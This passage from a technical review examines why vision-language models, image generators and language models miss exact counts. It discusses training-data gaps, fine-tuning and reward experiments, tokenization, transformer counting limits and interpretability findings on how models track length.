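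### Can a model be exact without either method?

Gemini 3.7 Flash's range of 150 is far beyond human subitizing, and human estimation is not precise enough to explain it. In the w × n model, an estimator would need a Weber fraction of about 0.0026 to name 150 dots correctly 80% of the time. That is almost 60 times as precise as an adult with a Weber fraction of 0.15.

Multiplying rows by columns can't fully explain the result. Half of the displays with 80 or more dots were close to regular grids, but the model must also have got most of the scattered ones right to reach 80% accuracy overall. There were only six pictures of each size, so the model's exact limit is uncertain.

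Gemini 3.7 Flash may have counted before it answered. Although it printed only a number, it typically used 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer. For pictures of 150 dots it used 3,146, or about 21 per dot, which is enough to list every dot's position. Jia and colleagues couldn't turn this model's reasoning off, so they couldn't test whether it was necessary.

The exact range was much smaller in models that answered without hidden reasoning, such as Qwen3-VL-8B (6) and Qwen3-VL-32B (7). Turning reasoning off reduced Flash-Lite's range from 7 to 4 and GPT-5 mini's from 7 to 2. These results fit the hypothesis that larger exact numbers require a step-by-step process, but none of these models matches Gemini 3.7 Flash, even with reasoning on. Reasoning alone is not enough, since Grok 4.20 typically used 1,894 hidden reasoning tokens and still got a third of the dot pictures wrong.

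How a model counts while it reasons also affects its accuracy. When Jia and colleagues told Gemini 3.7 Flash to reason in its visible reply, its range fell from 150 to 80. In six of its 30 replies about pictures with 80 or more dots, the model counted row by row, and all six were exact. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added the estimates, and only eight were exact. The row-by-row replies may have come from more orderly pictures, but the hypothesis predicts this difference.

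A VLM might also keep many separate records at once, since a single image can be encoded as about 1,000 visual tokens. In Pang and colleagues' toy model, every stone on the Go board had its own token, and the model counted up to 49 stones perfectly. Nobody has shown whether Gemini 3.7 Flash keeps separate records in a similar way when it counts scattered dots.

Human counting is therefore a better guide to the tasks a VLM has to perform than to its limit, which needn't be about four as it is in people. A VLM has to separate the objects, include each one once and connect the total to a number word, but it may be able to keep track of many more objects at once than a person can. If its accuracy drops after five or six objects, the cause could be poor separation, losing track of which objects it has counted or a lack of suitable training, and the point at which accuracy drops isn't enough to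 tell which.

An ordinary diffusion model has fewer options because it develops all the objects together and can't finish one before starting the next. It has to give each object a separate place and make the number of places match the number requested. A language model that draws with code can use a loop to count the objects.

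## Does more or better training close the gap?

A model may miscount because its training data rarely connect number words with the right number of objects. Someone who posts a photo of six cats is more likely to write "a group of cats" than "six cats", because counting takes effort and few readers care about the exact number. If captions like these cause the errors, better training should remove them.

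### How often do captions give a number?

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, searched four training datasets for captions containing number words. They then read 100 of these captions from each dataset and checked whether the number described something visible in the picture.

| Training data | Captions with a number word | Captions with a true, visible count (estimate) |
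|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B, from the web | 8.8% | 1.7% |
| COCO, by paid workers | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5, partly by GPT-4 | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Molmo, partly by workers told to mention counts | 28.8% | 16.8% |

LAION-2B, a set of about two billion captioned pictures, has been the usual training data for open image generators. In the LLaVA data, many of the number words that failed the check were wrong counts written by GPT-4.

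People leave counts out of captions largely from habit. When Kamath and colleagues paid people to caption 100 COCO photographs under COCO's original instructions, 23 of the captions gave a true count. When the instructions asked for counts, between 38 and 43 did.

More counting data helped a little when the same researchers trained the VLM LLaVA-1.5 further on 26,000 examples. Its accuracy on photographs of 2 to 10 objects was 50.7% when 6.9% of the examples involved counting, and 54.4% when 39% did. The difference is about 19 of 507 photographs, so some of it could be due to chance. Collecting more ordinary web captions seems likely to improve counting only slowly. Across 32 versions of CLIP, counting improved with more computation, but if that trend continued, matching people would take several orders of magnitude more.

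Image generators depend on captions in the same way. Chen and colleagues point out that when a caption omits a detail in the picture, the generator gets no training in connecting that detail with words.

Jeong and colleagues measured how often each number from one to ten appears in LAION-2B. They used a language model to select captions where the number gives a quantity of physical things, rather than a price, a date or part of a product name such as "iPhone 5". Stable Diffusion 3 tended to be more accurate for the numbers that appeared more often. That correlation is weak evidence for a training gap, because the rarer numbers were also larger, and larger numbers of objects may be harder to draw however often they appear in the data.

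### Do rare numbers explain rough estimates?

In 2016, Steven Piantadosi argued that people estimate large numbers roughly because they rarely need them. He used the frequency of number words in text as a measure of how often people need each number, and found that this frequency falls approximately as 1/n². By that rule, people need "twenty" a hundredth as often as "two".

Suppose the mind places numbers along an internal scale of limited length, with the same amount of noise everywhere. Stretching the scale around a number makes the noise matter less there:

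typical error at n = noise ÷ stretch at n

But stretching one part of the scale squeezes another. The average error, weighted by need, is smallest when the stretch at n is proportional to the square root of the need for n. If need falls as 1/n², the stretch falls as 1/n and the error grows in proportion to n, as it does in the approximate number system. Piantadosi thus derived Weber's law without assuming it. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* describes the broader idea of efficient coding, that imprecision results from allocating limited mental resources well. Cheyette and Piantadosi's later model adds a limit on information, which makes small numbers exact.

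Diffusion training also puts little weight on rare numbers, because it minimises the average error over all pictures. If the numbers in captions followed the 1/n² rule, only about one in 1,000 would be "twenty-five", though LAION-2B would still contain about 33,000 such captions.

Piantadosi's argument applies only partly to diffusion models. His observer is penalized for errors in number, whereas a diffusion model is penalized for errors in predicting noise. His observer also has a fixed capacity to divide among numbers, while a model with billions of parameters may have spare capacity but too few examples. Training a model on data in which every number is equally common would partly test the argument. Under Piantadosi's derivation, errors would then be the same size for every number. If large numbers are still harder, something besides their rarity is causing the difficulty.

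### Clean pictures of up to fifty objects

Zhao and colleagues built training data without the usual faults, making every number from 1 to 50 equally common and every caption correct. They had FLUX.1-dev draw single objects as black line art, cut out the 250 best, and had a program paste copies of one object at random, non-overlapping positions on a grey background.

They used between 1,000 and 500,000 of these pictures to train three models further: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5 billion parameters), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8 billion) and FLUX.1-dev (12 billion). They then tested each model on drawing 1 to 50 rabbits, which had not appeared in those training pictures. The counting program CountGD checked the results. It had counted pasted rabbits almost perfectly, but generated ones may be harder to count.

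No combination of model and data reached 23% exact accuracy, even on the training prompts. More data didn't reliably help. FLUX.1-dev missed the requested number by 4.3 objects on average after training on 1,000 pictures and by 4.5 after training on 500,000.

The approximate results were much better. FLUX.1-dev missed by 13.8 objects on average before this training, and training on the first 1,000 pictures removed about two-thirds of that error. After 5,000 pictures, it missed by 2.0 objects on requests for 10 to 20 and by 3.4 on requests for 20 to 30. An adult with a Weber fraction of 0.15 who estimated at a glance would miss by about 1.8 and 3.0 on the same requests. A gap in training therefore explains much of the model's failure to produce even roughly the right number of objects, at least for simple drawings.

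Above 30, the same model missed by 7.6 objects on average. Drawing 40 every time would have missed by only about 5.

#### What the starting noise prefers

Zhao and colleagues combined each of 100 starting noises with 3,000 prompts to find out what else was setting the number, using the FLUX.1-dev model trained on 5,000 pictures. When the prompt asked for 30 to 50 objects, most starting noises tended to produce a particular number regardless of the number requested. One usually gave about 23 objects and another about 40, and both still did so in a model trained on 100,000 pictures.

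The objects also stayed in nearly the same places when their number changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the noise sets the places and the prompt determines what appears there. They also think training strengthens the layout's dependence on noise, because a layout is easier to learn from noise than from a number word. That could help explain why Yue and Vance found no such fixed count in SD3.5-M as released.

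Next, they built the requested number into the noise. A program chose one box per object and altered the noise inside each box. They then trained FLUX.1-dev again with this noise. The table gives the percentage of pictures with exactly the right number of objects.

| Method | 1–10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | Over 30 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 77.8 | 19.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 20.0 |
| Ordinary noise, prompt lists every object | 83.3 | 30.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 25.8 |
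| Smooth bump added in each box | 86.7 | 62.0 | 30.0 | 12.4 | 39.2 |
| Same noise pattern in each box | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.6 | 63.8 | 81.0 |
| Weaker noise in each box | 87.8 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 75.0 | 85.3 |

The program did the counting here, as it did when Yue and Vance planted a grid. But the same network, trained on the same 5,000 pictures, could evidently keep more than 30 rabbits separate. It lacked a way to turn the number word into the matching number of places.

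The most accurate methods produced less natural pictures. The smooth bump caused no visible loss of quality, and it also raised accuracy in realistic scenes with two to six objects, from 74.8% to 86.3%.

#### Can the model recognise a number it can't draw?

Zhao and colleagues, like Yue and Vance, tested which number in the prompt best helps the model predict noise added to a picture. They tried every number from one to fifty on pictures of rabbits and took the number that helped most as the model's answer. FLUX.1-dev was right 2.5% of the time before the extra training and 3.3% afterwards, compared with 2% for random guessing. Its answers suggested that it could tell "few" from "many" but little more.

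The test may understate the model's ability to distinguish numbers. To save computation, the researchers first narrowed the 50 numbers to 20 and then compared those more carefully. The right number's average rank improved from about 20th to about 10th. A random ordering of 20 candidates would also put it about tenth, so the improvement is not good evidence for the researchers' view that the second stage helped. Yue and Vance got a clearer signal from SD3.5-M by comparing only two numbers at selected noise levels.

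### Is this a failure of scaling?

Zhao and colleagues concluded that scaling doesn't solve the problem and that the limit is architectural. Their training method makes both conclusions hard to support. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small adapter beside them:

new weights = original weights + B × A

B and A are thin matrices. At the size the researchers chose, the adapter for a block of 3,000 by 3,000 weights would have 96,000 adjustable values, compared with nine million in the block. The experiment tested how much a small correction can change a large model, not what the whole model could learn.

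The amount of training also stayed the same as the data grew. Training for 10,000 steps of 64 pictures each amounts to 640 passes through the smallest set but little more than one through the largest, which has 500,000 pictures. SD3.5-M did best after 3,000 steps, when it had been trained on fewer than half of those 500,000.

The comparison of model sizes has a similar weakness, because FLUX.1-dev and the two Stable Diffusion models come from different companies and had different earlier training. Comparing the two Stable Diffusion models with each other is fairer. They scored about the same on random layouts, but size did help on an easier task. When Zhao and colleagues trained and tested them on objects in a fixed grid, the larger model reached 52.7% and the smaller one 41.2%.

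Low accuracy on the training prompts also suggests a problem with the training setup. The model has not fitted its data even after 640 passes through 1,000 pictures, and the small adapter or the training objective could be the cause as easily as the architecture.

### Learning to count to ten from scratch

Jeong and colleagues avoided adapters by training small diffusion models of about 90 million parameters from scratch. The images showed one to ten identical spheres from above, with none hidden behind another. The models received the requested number as a simple code instead of a word, so no text encoder could distort it. A separate classifier, which was almost never wrong, counted the spheres.

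Trained on 100,000 pictures, the standard model drew the right number of objects about 96% of the time. A version with only 40 million parameters reached 98.8% with a different training setting. Ordinary diffusion architectures can therefore learn to produce exact numbers up to ten, at least in very simple scenes.

Models trained on only 2,000 pictures were almost perfect because they had memorised them. Those trained on 10,000 or 50,000 did much worse, since they had too many pictures to memorise and too few to learn the general rule. At 10,000, one model drew a single sphere correctly every time but ten spheres only 44% of the time. Every number was equally common, so large numbers are evidently harder for reasons other than rarity.

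Training for longer could also make counting worse. With 10,000 training pictures, accuracy peaked early, in one case after 2,000 of 20,000 steps, and then fell as the model drew too few spheres. The training loss kept falling and the generated pictures stayed sharp. The loss measures how well the model predicts noise, which can improve while counting gets worse.

The internal codes for different numbers also became more alike in the model trained on 10,000 pictures. Jeong and colleagues tried a fixed encoder that had already learned to separate these codes, but accuracy still collapsed. The denoiser received separate codes but did not reliably draw the corresponding number, so this looks like a readout failure caused by a gap in training.

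#### Imbalance, clutter and new combinations

To test the effect of rarity, Jeong and colleagues made large numbers less common in some of the data sets. This mattered less than the total number of pictures, and with 100,000 pictures the models did well either way. But "one" was only 7.5 times as common as "ten" in the imbalanced sets, while under the 1/n² rule it would be 100 times as common, so the experiment doesn't show that the imbalance in real captions is harmless.

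Scene complexity had a larger effect. When each picture had two objects, the same models learned to match colours to shapes and to place one sphere at a given angle from another. With up to ten objects and only 10,000 pictures, they got worse at both tasks, though their counting declined more.

A larger model trained on 10,000 pictures of cars on varied backgrounds drew the right number 70% of the time when the cars' positions were random and 99% when they were fixed. But with fixed positions, each number had its own arrangement, with one car always in the first sector of a circle, two in the first and second, and so on. The model could therefore succeed by learning ten patterns, much as people learn the faces of a die.

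Finally, the researchers combined ten colours with ten numbers and left 10, 30, 50 or 80 of the 100 combinations out of training. A model might see five red spheres and six blue ones but never five blue ones. Accuracy on the missing combinations fell as the researchers left out more, and adding data only partly helped. The models' wrong answers were usually off by one, so they had learned something about number. But under Gelman and Gallistel's abstraction principle, a child who can count out five red blocks doesn't need separate practice with blue ones.

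Jeong and colleagues also trained an adapter for Stable Diffusion 3 on about 1,500 more realistic pictures. The model got better at placing objects to the left or right of each other, but its counting got worse even as its training loss fell.

### Rewarding the right number

If the ordinary loss is barely affected by number, training can target number directly. In an early example, *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), Roni Paiss and colleagues trained CLIP to score a correct caption higher than a copy with the wrong number. Kamath and colleagues cite it as evidence that such models' architecture does not prevent them from learning to count.

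*Flow-GRPO* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the image generator SD3.5-M. The model draws a group of pictures for one prompt, and an object detector counts the objects in each. A picture's reward falls as its relative error grows, much like a NumBench score, so a picture with three giraffes instead of four gets 0.75. Training then makes pictures that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. SD3.5-M's counting score on the GenEval benchmark rose from 0.50 to 0.95.

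The same detector gave the rewards and the final score, so the model might have learned only to raise the detector's score. Zhao and colleagues had people count the objects in pictures the model made from a different set of simple prompts, and the gain for small numbers persisted. The table compares the model with GPT-4o's image generator from 2025.

| Objects requested | SD3.5-M after *Flow-GRPO* | GPT-4o |
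|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 100% |
| 4 | 95% | 92.5% |
| 5 | 43.8% | 71.3% |
| 6 | 30% | 57.5% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 55% |
| 8 | 7.5% | 57.5% |
| 9 | 2.5% | 65% |
| 10 | 5% | 12.5% |

The sharp drop after four comes where the rewards stopped, because GenEval's counting prompts only go up to four. The drop also looks just like the human subitizing limit, but a sharp limit near four is weak evidence of a human-like mechanism unless we know which numbers the model's training covered.

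Some of the gain extends to numbers just above those used in training. In a separate test, *Flow-GRPO* reports that training on two to four objects raised accuracy on five and six from 0.13 to 0.48. The gain doesn't seem to reach much further, since the reward-trained versions of SD3.5-M that Yue and Vance tested still didn't follow numbers past ten.

The gains transfer much better to new objects than to larger numbers. When the training prompts covered 60 kinds of object, SD3.5-M's counting score on 20 other kinds rose from 0.53 to 0.86. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) applied a related method to another generator, FUDOKI, and raised its score on unseen objects from 0.66 to 0.82. SD3.5-M did not make a jump to larger numbers comparable to the one children make once they understand counting.

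A reward model that counts poorly can still improve a generator's counting. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) used CLIP for the rewards and found better counting. The training only compares images within a group, so CLIP only has to score the better ones higher, without identifying the exact number. In a check, CLIP scored prompts with the right number higher than prompts with half or double that number. But telling seven from fourteen is much easier than telling seven from eight, so such a reward model may stop being useful once the generator's counts are nearly right.

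Training with rewards can also make images worse in other ways. SD3.5-M reached the same GenEval score with or without a penalty for drifting from the original model, but without the penalty, an automatic rating of picture quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77.

### Which failures were training gaps?

SD3.5-M's errors with up to four objects were mostly due to inadequate training, since the same architecture rarely makes them after reward training. The small models trained from scratch support the same conclusion for up to ten objects in simple scenes, and FLUX.1-dev's progress on line drawings supports it for rough accuracy up to about thirty. Commercial generators have also improved from one release to the next, though their developers rarely disclose what they changed.

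No training method described here has taught an ordinary diffusion model to reliably draw exactly 37 objects from the number word alone. None has produced a model that handles numbers far beyond its training range, or unseen combinations, as reliably as familiar ones.

These failures don't prove that the architecture is incapable. One successful training recipe would show that it can do the task, but a failed recipe rules out only itself and perhaps some similar ones. Zhao and colleagues, Yue and Vance, and Jeong and colleagues in their work on Stable Diffusion 3 all trained small adapters with the ordinary denoising loss, so their failures are evidence against much the same recipe. The models that Jeong and colleagues trained from scratch had no adapters, but they were small, used the same kind of loss and learned from at most 100,000 pictures. Pang and colleagues' Go-board model likewise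 failed just where its training stopped.

A failure caused by a training gap can still be hard to fix, however. If a generator needs examples or rewards for each new range of numbers, and for many combinations of number and object, developers will always leave some requests uncovered. For now, having a program lay out the objects is a more reliable fix for those requests.

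## Do language models miss exact numbers in text for the same reasons?

When a language model is asked to count the letters in a word, it doesn't receive the individual letters. When it is asked to count the items in a passage, it receives all of them but has to combine them into a total. To write a sentence of exactly twelve words, it has to keep count of its own words while writing and end the sentence at the twelfth.

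### Counting letters the model never receives

Before a language model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains that tokenizers assign tokens to frequent sequences of letters, so a token need not be a word or a syllable. "Strawberry" might become "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model receives an identification number for each piece. The number for "berry" doesn't show that the piece contains two r's, so the model can know this only if it has learned it from its training text.

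This problem has no close counterpart in subitizing, because a viewer sees every dot. The model is more like a person who has to say how many r's are in a word they have only heard.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight open models could count the characters in a word. Without reasoning, the models were right for 97.7% of English words that were a single token but only 46.2% of those with six or more tokens. Words with more tokens are also longer, which may explain part of the drop. A fairer comparison is between English words and random strings of the same length, which break into smaller tokens (1.9 characters on average instead of 3.2). Results for the two kinds of input differed clearly in only 25 of 197 comparisons across the benchmark's tasks, but models did better on the random strings in 23 of those.

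*CharBench* (2025) reports that accuracy in its counting tasks depends more on how often the character occurs than on how the tokenizer splits the word, so tokenization does not fully explain the errors.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) also reports signs of a readout failure. The researchers asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter appears in a word. The answer was always one, two or three. The models had to answer immediately, and their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1". Yet the researchers could use probes to recover the letter count from early and middle layers, and they traced the errors to a few late components that lower the probability of the right answer. They tested the probes on new words, but similar words, such as "berry"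 and "berries", could have been split between the training and test sets.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the most advanced models answered the "strawberry" question correctly but still made mistakes on slight variations. Gemini failed on a version with an extra r and a distracting parenthesis. These examples came from attempts to trip up models that are now a year old, so they don't give a current error rate. Developers also appear to have trained recent models on this question, so a correct answer is weak evidence of a general ability.

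A model that reasons before answering can spell the word out with the letters separated. Each letter then usually gets its own token, and the task becomes counting items.

### When can a transformer count?

Most language models are transformers, which process the tokens of a text in parallel through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from other tokens. An average alone is not enough for counting, because a list and the same list repeated twice have the same average. To count, the model also needs information about the length of the text.

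Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, analysed how a transformer could count the copies of one token in a sequence such as "a a b b a c c d a". If each kind of token has its own axis in the model's internal space, averaging over the sequence gives

average = 4/9 a + 2/9 b + 2/9 c + 1/9 d

Multiplying the "a" part by the length, nine, gives exactly four. This method needs a separate axis for each kind of token, so the model's width (the number of values in each token's vector) must be at least the size of its vocabulary. In a narrower model, the vectors overlap and the other tokens disturb the count. Once the vocabulary is at least twice the width, the error on some sequences of n tokens grows at least as fast as √n. Real models are far too narrow for this method, with widths typically of several thousand and vocabularies that often exceed 100,000 tokens.

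A narrow model could instead have a token attend only to copies of itself. If there are c copies, each gets a share of 1/c, and the next part of the network has to turn 1/c back into c. That is easy for small numbers, because 1 and 1/2 are far apart, but 1/100 and 1/101 differ by only about 0.0001. Yehudai and colleagues prove that an exact conversion needs a network whose width grows with the length of the text. If the share carried a fixed amount of noise, the error would be about

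error in count ≈ noise × c²

Such errors would grow faster than those of the approximate number system (ANS), which grow in proportion to c.

For transformers with many layers, the researchers prove a more general limit. Some sequence with N copies of one token must produce

error ≥ N/2 − C/(m^(1/d) − 1)

where m is the vocabulary size, d is the width, and C depends on the model's weights and can grow exponentially with the number of layers. For a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000, the subtracted term is about 350 × C. The formula therefore rules out very little for a model of that size, although the researchers describe the limit as inherent in the architecture.

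Their experiments are more informative. Small transformers trained from scratch got worse as the vocabulary outgrew the width, until they did no better than guessing. More layers delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Four ready-made models with 2 to 4 billion parameters all made larger errors on longer sequences, but Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training data included much more code, mathematics or logic, did far better than Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. The models are similar in size and design, so training probably explains much of that difference.

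The length of the training examples matters too. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) trained small transformers to count up to 50 copies of a letter and separately taught them the order of the numbers up to 100. These models scored 0% on counts from 51 to 100, much as a child can recite number words without knowing how to use them. When the training data also included a second letter that appeared up to 100 times, some versions counted the first letter perfectly up to 100. As with the image generators, the models generalized more easily to new objects than to larger numbers.

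Other training formats let four-layer transformers count past 50, but different forms of counting needed different ways of encoding position. Older recurrent networks succeeded at every form of counting. They read one token at a time, so they can learn to add one at each step, while a transformer has to fit any sequence of steps into its layers.

### Do models keep a running count?

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models to count the items in 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. On lists of common words, accuracy ranged from 30% to 86%. All seven models were 7 to 24 percentage points more accurate on lists of random strings, although those lists had about four times as many tokens per item. Having more tokens therefore doesn't by itself make a list harder to count, though random strings may be easier to tell apart.

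The models made different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B usually answered too low, and OLMo 2 32B kept giving the same few middle-sized numbers. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5 32B was right on every list of ten items but on only 5% of lists of eleven, because it tended to replace odd numbers with nearby even ones. An estimator whose spread grows smoothly with the number could not produce such a drop in accuracy.

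When the models were wrong, a probe on the activation just before the answer still recovered the true number 85% to 96% of the time. The probe read a single activation, so the researchers didn't have to add anything up themselves, as they had in the Go-board experiment. But most common words are probably a single token, so the length of the text nearly determines the number of items, and the probe may have relied on length. Attempts to correct the answers by changing the models' internal activity had mixed results. Changing the output of one late component in Qwen 2.5 32B corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong.

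*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gives better evidence that models use an internal count. The researchers replaced the activations for the last eight to twelve items of a sequence with those from another sequence, without changing the text. The model gpt-oss-20b then continued exactly from the other sequence's count in 10 of 13 cases. Two other models did so in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18 cases. Replacements from a sequence with the same count changed nothing. In all six models studied, higher counts were harder to read from the last layer.

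### How Claude tracks the length of a line

Many documents limit the width of their lines, so a model that predicts the next token has to predict where each line breaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published October 2025) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, the lines hold about 50 characters and the current one already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit, so the model starts a new line.

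Claude doesn't receive characters any more than other models do, but it has learned roughly how many each token contains. Some of its attention heads first make a rough estimate:

characters so far ≈ tokens since the last line break × 4

Four is about the average length of a token, and the heads adjust the estimate when recent tokens are longer or shorter. Other heads compare the adjusted estimate with the width of earlier lines to find how much room is left. Later layers compare that room with the length of the next word.

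Ten internal features represent the number of characters so far, each active over its own range. One responds from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count rises. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place, and note that number coding in brains also widens as numbers grow. The features that respond near the end of a line resemble boundary cells, which fire at a certain distance from a wall.

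The model uses this count. When the researchers replaced the activations for 42 characters with the average for another number, they changed whether Claude broke the line. The early estimate is typically off by about five characters. The researchers also disrupted the count with what they call visual illusions. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in lists of code changes, drew some attention heads away from the previous line break and made a new line less likely. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

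The widening ranges don't show that Claude has anything like an ANS. The model gets more practice with small counts because every line passes through them, and only long lines reach the large ones. Piantadosi's argument predicts that any system with limited capacity, biological or not, will be less precise for rarer numbers.

The study shows that tokenization doesn't always prevent a model from counting characters. Line breaks are common in training text and a good estimate helps a model predict them, while questions about the letters in a word are rare and need an exact answer. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up study, reports that a larger model isn't necessarily better at predicting line breaks.

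### Writing exactly twelve words

A language model writes one token at a time and can't delete what it has written. To write a twelve-word sentence, it needs a running count, a record of the target and a plan for stopping. If the eleventh word is "the", the twelfth has to be a noun to finish the sentence properly, and there may not be a noun that fits what came before. The model stops by producing an end token, which has to be unlikely after eleven words and likely after twelve.

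*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) studied requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". Llama 3.1 70B almost always wrote the right number of words for targets below 11. Its errors grew slowly for longer targets, reaching a median of just under four words at a target of 24. An adult with a Weber fraction of 0.15 who estimated 24 items would have a median error of about 2.4.

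The researchers found three attention heads that attend to the requested length while the model writes. One responds most strongly early in the sentence, one in the middle and one near the end, and their combined response rises as the target approaches. When the researchers copied the activations for a shorter target into the prompt, the model tended to end its sentence at that length. The same heads help the model end strings whose length it has to infer from earlier examples. The heads compare position with target much as Claude's heads do for line width.

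Exact lengths are harder when the sentence also has to answer a question. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The models complied 49.5% of the time, with an average error of only 0.7 words. When six of them were allowed any length from 8 to 12 words, they complied 89.4% of the time. GPT-5.5 ran without reasoning, so the results may understate what the strongest systems can do.

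Compliance also depended on how the instruction was worded. It fell to 28.9% when "Answer using exactly N words" was changed to "Avoid using any number of words other than N". In a separate comparison of nine models, compliance fell from 54.9% to 36.7% when a positively worded instruction put the number at the end. Imprecise counting alone wouldn't explain these drops, because the required number of words stayed the same.

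For longer texts, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested 26 models on requests for 16 to 8,192 words. They scored each answer by its relative error:

deviation = (words written − words requested) ÷ words requested

score = 100 × e^(5 × deviation) if the text is too short

score = 100 × e^(−2 × deviation) if it is too long

A text that is 10% too short scores 61, and one that is 10% too long scores 82. The table shows results for two of the best models on requests for an exact length.

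| Words requested | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | Above 80 | Above 70 |
| 256 to 2,048 | Above 70 | Falls from 81 to 37 |
| 4,096 and 8,192 | Not consistently above 40 | Not consistently above 40 |

Averaged over all lengths, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better. *Length Value Model* (2026) uses a newer version of the test that sets the length in each model's own tokens, so its scores aren't comparable with these.

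### What reasoning and code change

Reasoning lets a model count before it answers. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a draft in its reasoning, counted the words and revised if the number was wrong. This helped somewhat with short texts but not with long ones. Across all lengths, reasoning raised that model's score from 55.4 to 61.3, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell from 48.4 to 44.0. Models can also make errors in the reasoning itself. When Yehudai and colleagues had Gemma 2 count step by step, it added items that weren't in the list and sometimes wrote as if it had run code.

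*Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) describes a simpler method, in which the model prints a countdown with one number for each word. Because the counting is written out in the text, the model only has to produce the next number and stop at zero. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026), an outside program counts instead and inserts the length so far at the end of each sentence.

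A model that can run code has an even easier way to count letters or items. A short program reads individual characters, so tokenization doesn't matter as long as the model copies the text into the program correctly. When a model has to write to an exact word count, code can only check a draft, and the model still has to find a sentence that makes sense and has the right number of words.

### Which errors resemble human estimation?

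Language models seem to have something like the compressed number scale psychologists have proposed for people. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that models represent larger numbers closer together, roughly as on a logarithmic scale. If noise were equal along the whole scale, errors would grow with the size of the number, as they do in the approximate number system (ANS). But the finding concerns the values of written numbers, such as 20 and 30, and a model could place these correctly on a scale without being able to count twenty words.

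Llama's sentence lengths fit the comparison with estimation fairly well, since they are nearly exact for small targets and rougher as the targets grow. The long texts in LIFEBench fit it poorly, because an estimator with a constant Weber fraction makes the same relative error at every length, so its score wouldn't fall as requests got longer. With a Weber fraction of 0.15, its score would average about 70 whether the request was for 16 words or 8,192.

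The psychologists' distinction between naming a number and producing it is more useful here. Zhang and colleagues also asked models to report how many words they had written. In their examples, models wrote too much and reported too few words when the requested length was short, but wrote too little and reported too many when it was long. A model asked for 1,000 words might stop at 700 because it overestimates how much it has written. It might also report 1,000 only because that number was in the request, as GLM-4-9B-Chat seemed to do. Having the model count the words in someone else's text, with no target in the prompt, would help separate these explanations.

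Models also score low on long requests partly because they sometimes stop early, refuse the task or avoid it in some other way. At 8,192 words, this happened in more than 10% of answers on average. Many models may also have had little training in writing at such lengths. Two LongWriter models, adapted for long texts, scored 22 and 32 points higher on these requests than the models they started from.

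## How can one tell why a system did not follow an explicit instruction?

When a language model writes 700 words instead of the requested 1,000, the text looks much the same whether the model miscounted, had little training on long answers or stopped early for some other reason. Researchers can narrow down the cause by asking six questions, ordered roughly from least to most effort. This order also helps with interpretation, since there is little point in looking for where an image model lost the requested number if a faulty detector miscounted the objects in the picture.

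| Question | A yes supports | A no supports | Neither answer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the judge assess the output correctly? | A real failure | An error by the judge | Why the system failed |
| Does changing the instruction change the output in the right direction? | Loose following | Ignoring the requirement, or being unable to use it | Where the information gets lost |
| Can a probe decode the requirement inside the model? | The information reaches that point | A missing representation, if many kinds of probe fail | Whether the model uses the information |
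| Does changing that internal state change the output to match? | The state influences the output | A readout failure, if the probe succeeded | Whether the model had the right value before the researcher intervened |
| Does another response format or input route succeed? | An ability that the first format did not bring out | A more general limit, or a poor choice of alternatives | Whether the new route did part of the work |
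| Does targeted training help beyond the trained cases? | A training gap | The failure of one training recipe | Where in the model the fault was |

Comparing probes for the right answer with probes for the model's output, layer by layer, can suggest where the two diverge. For example, El-Shangiti and colleagues found that performance levelled off for probes of the true count at earlier layers than the layers where probes of the model's stated count performed best.

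### Twenty objects in SD3.5-M

SD3.5-M usually draws fewer than nine objects when asked for twenty. Counting errors do not explain this shortfall, because people counted the objects, and when Yue and Vance had 48 of the images with many objects recounted, the new counts differed by only about 13% on average. Replacing "twenty" with another large number changes how many objects the model draws, but in no consistent direction. A probe can still put large numbers in the right order from the text encoding, so information about their size reaches at least that stage.

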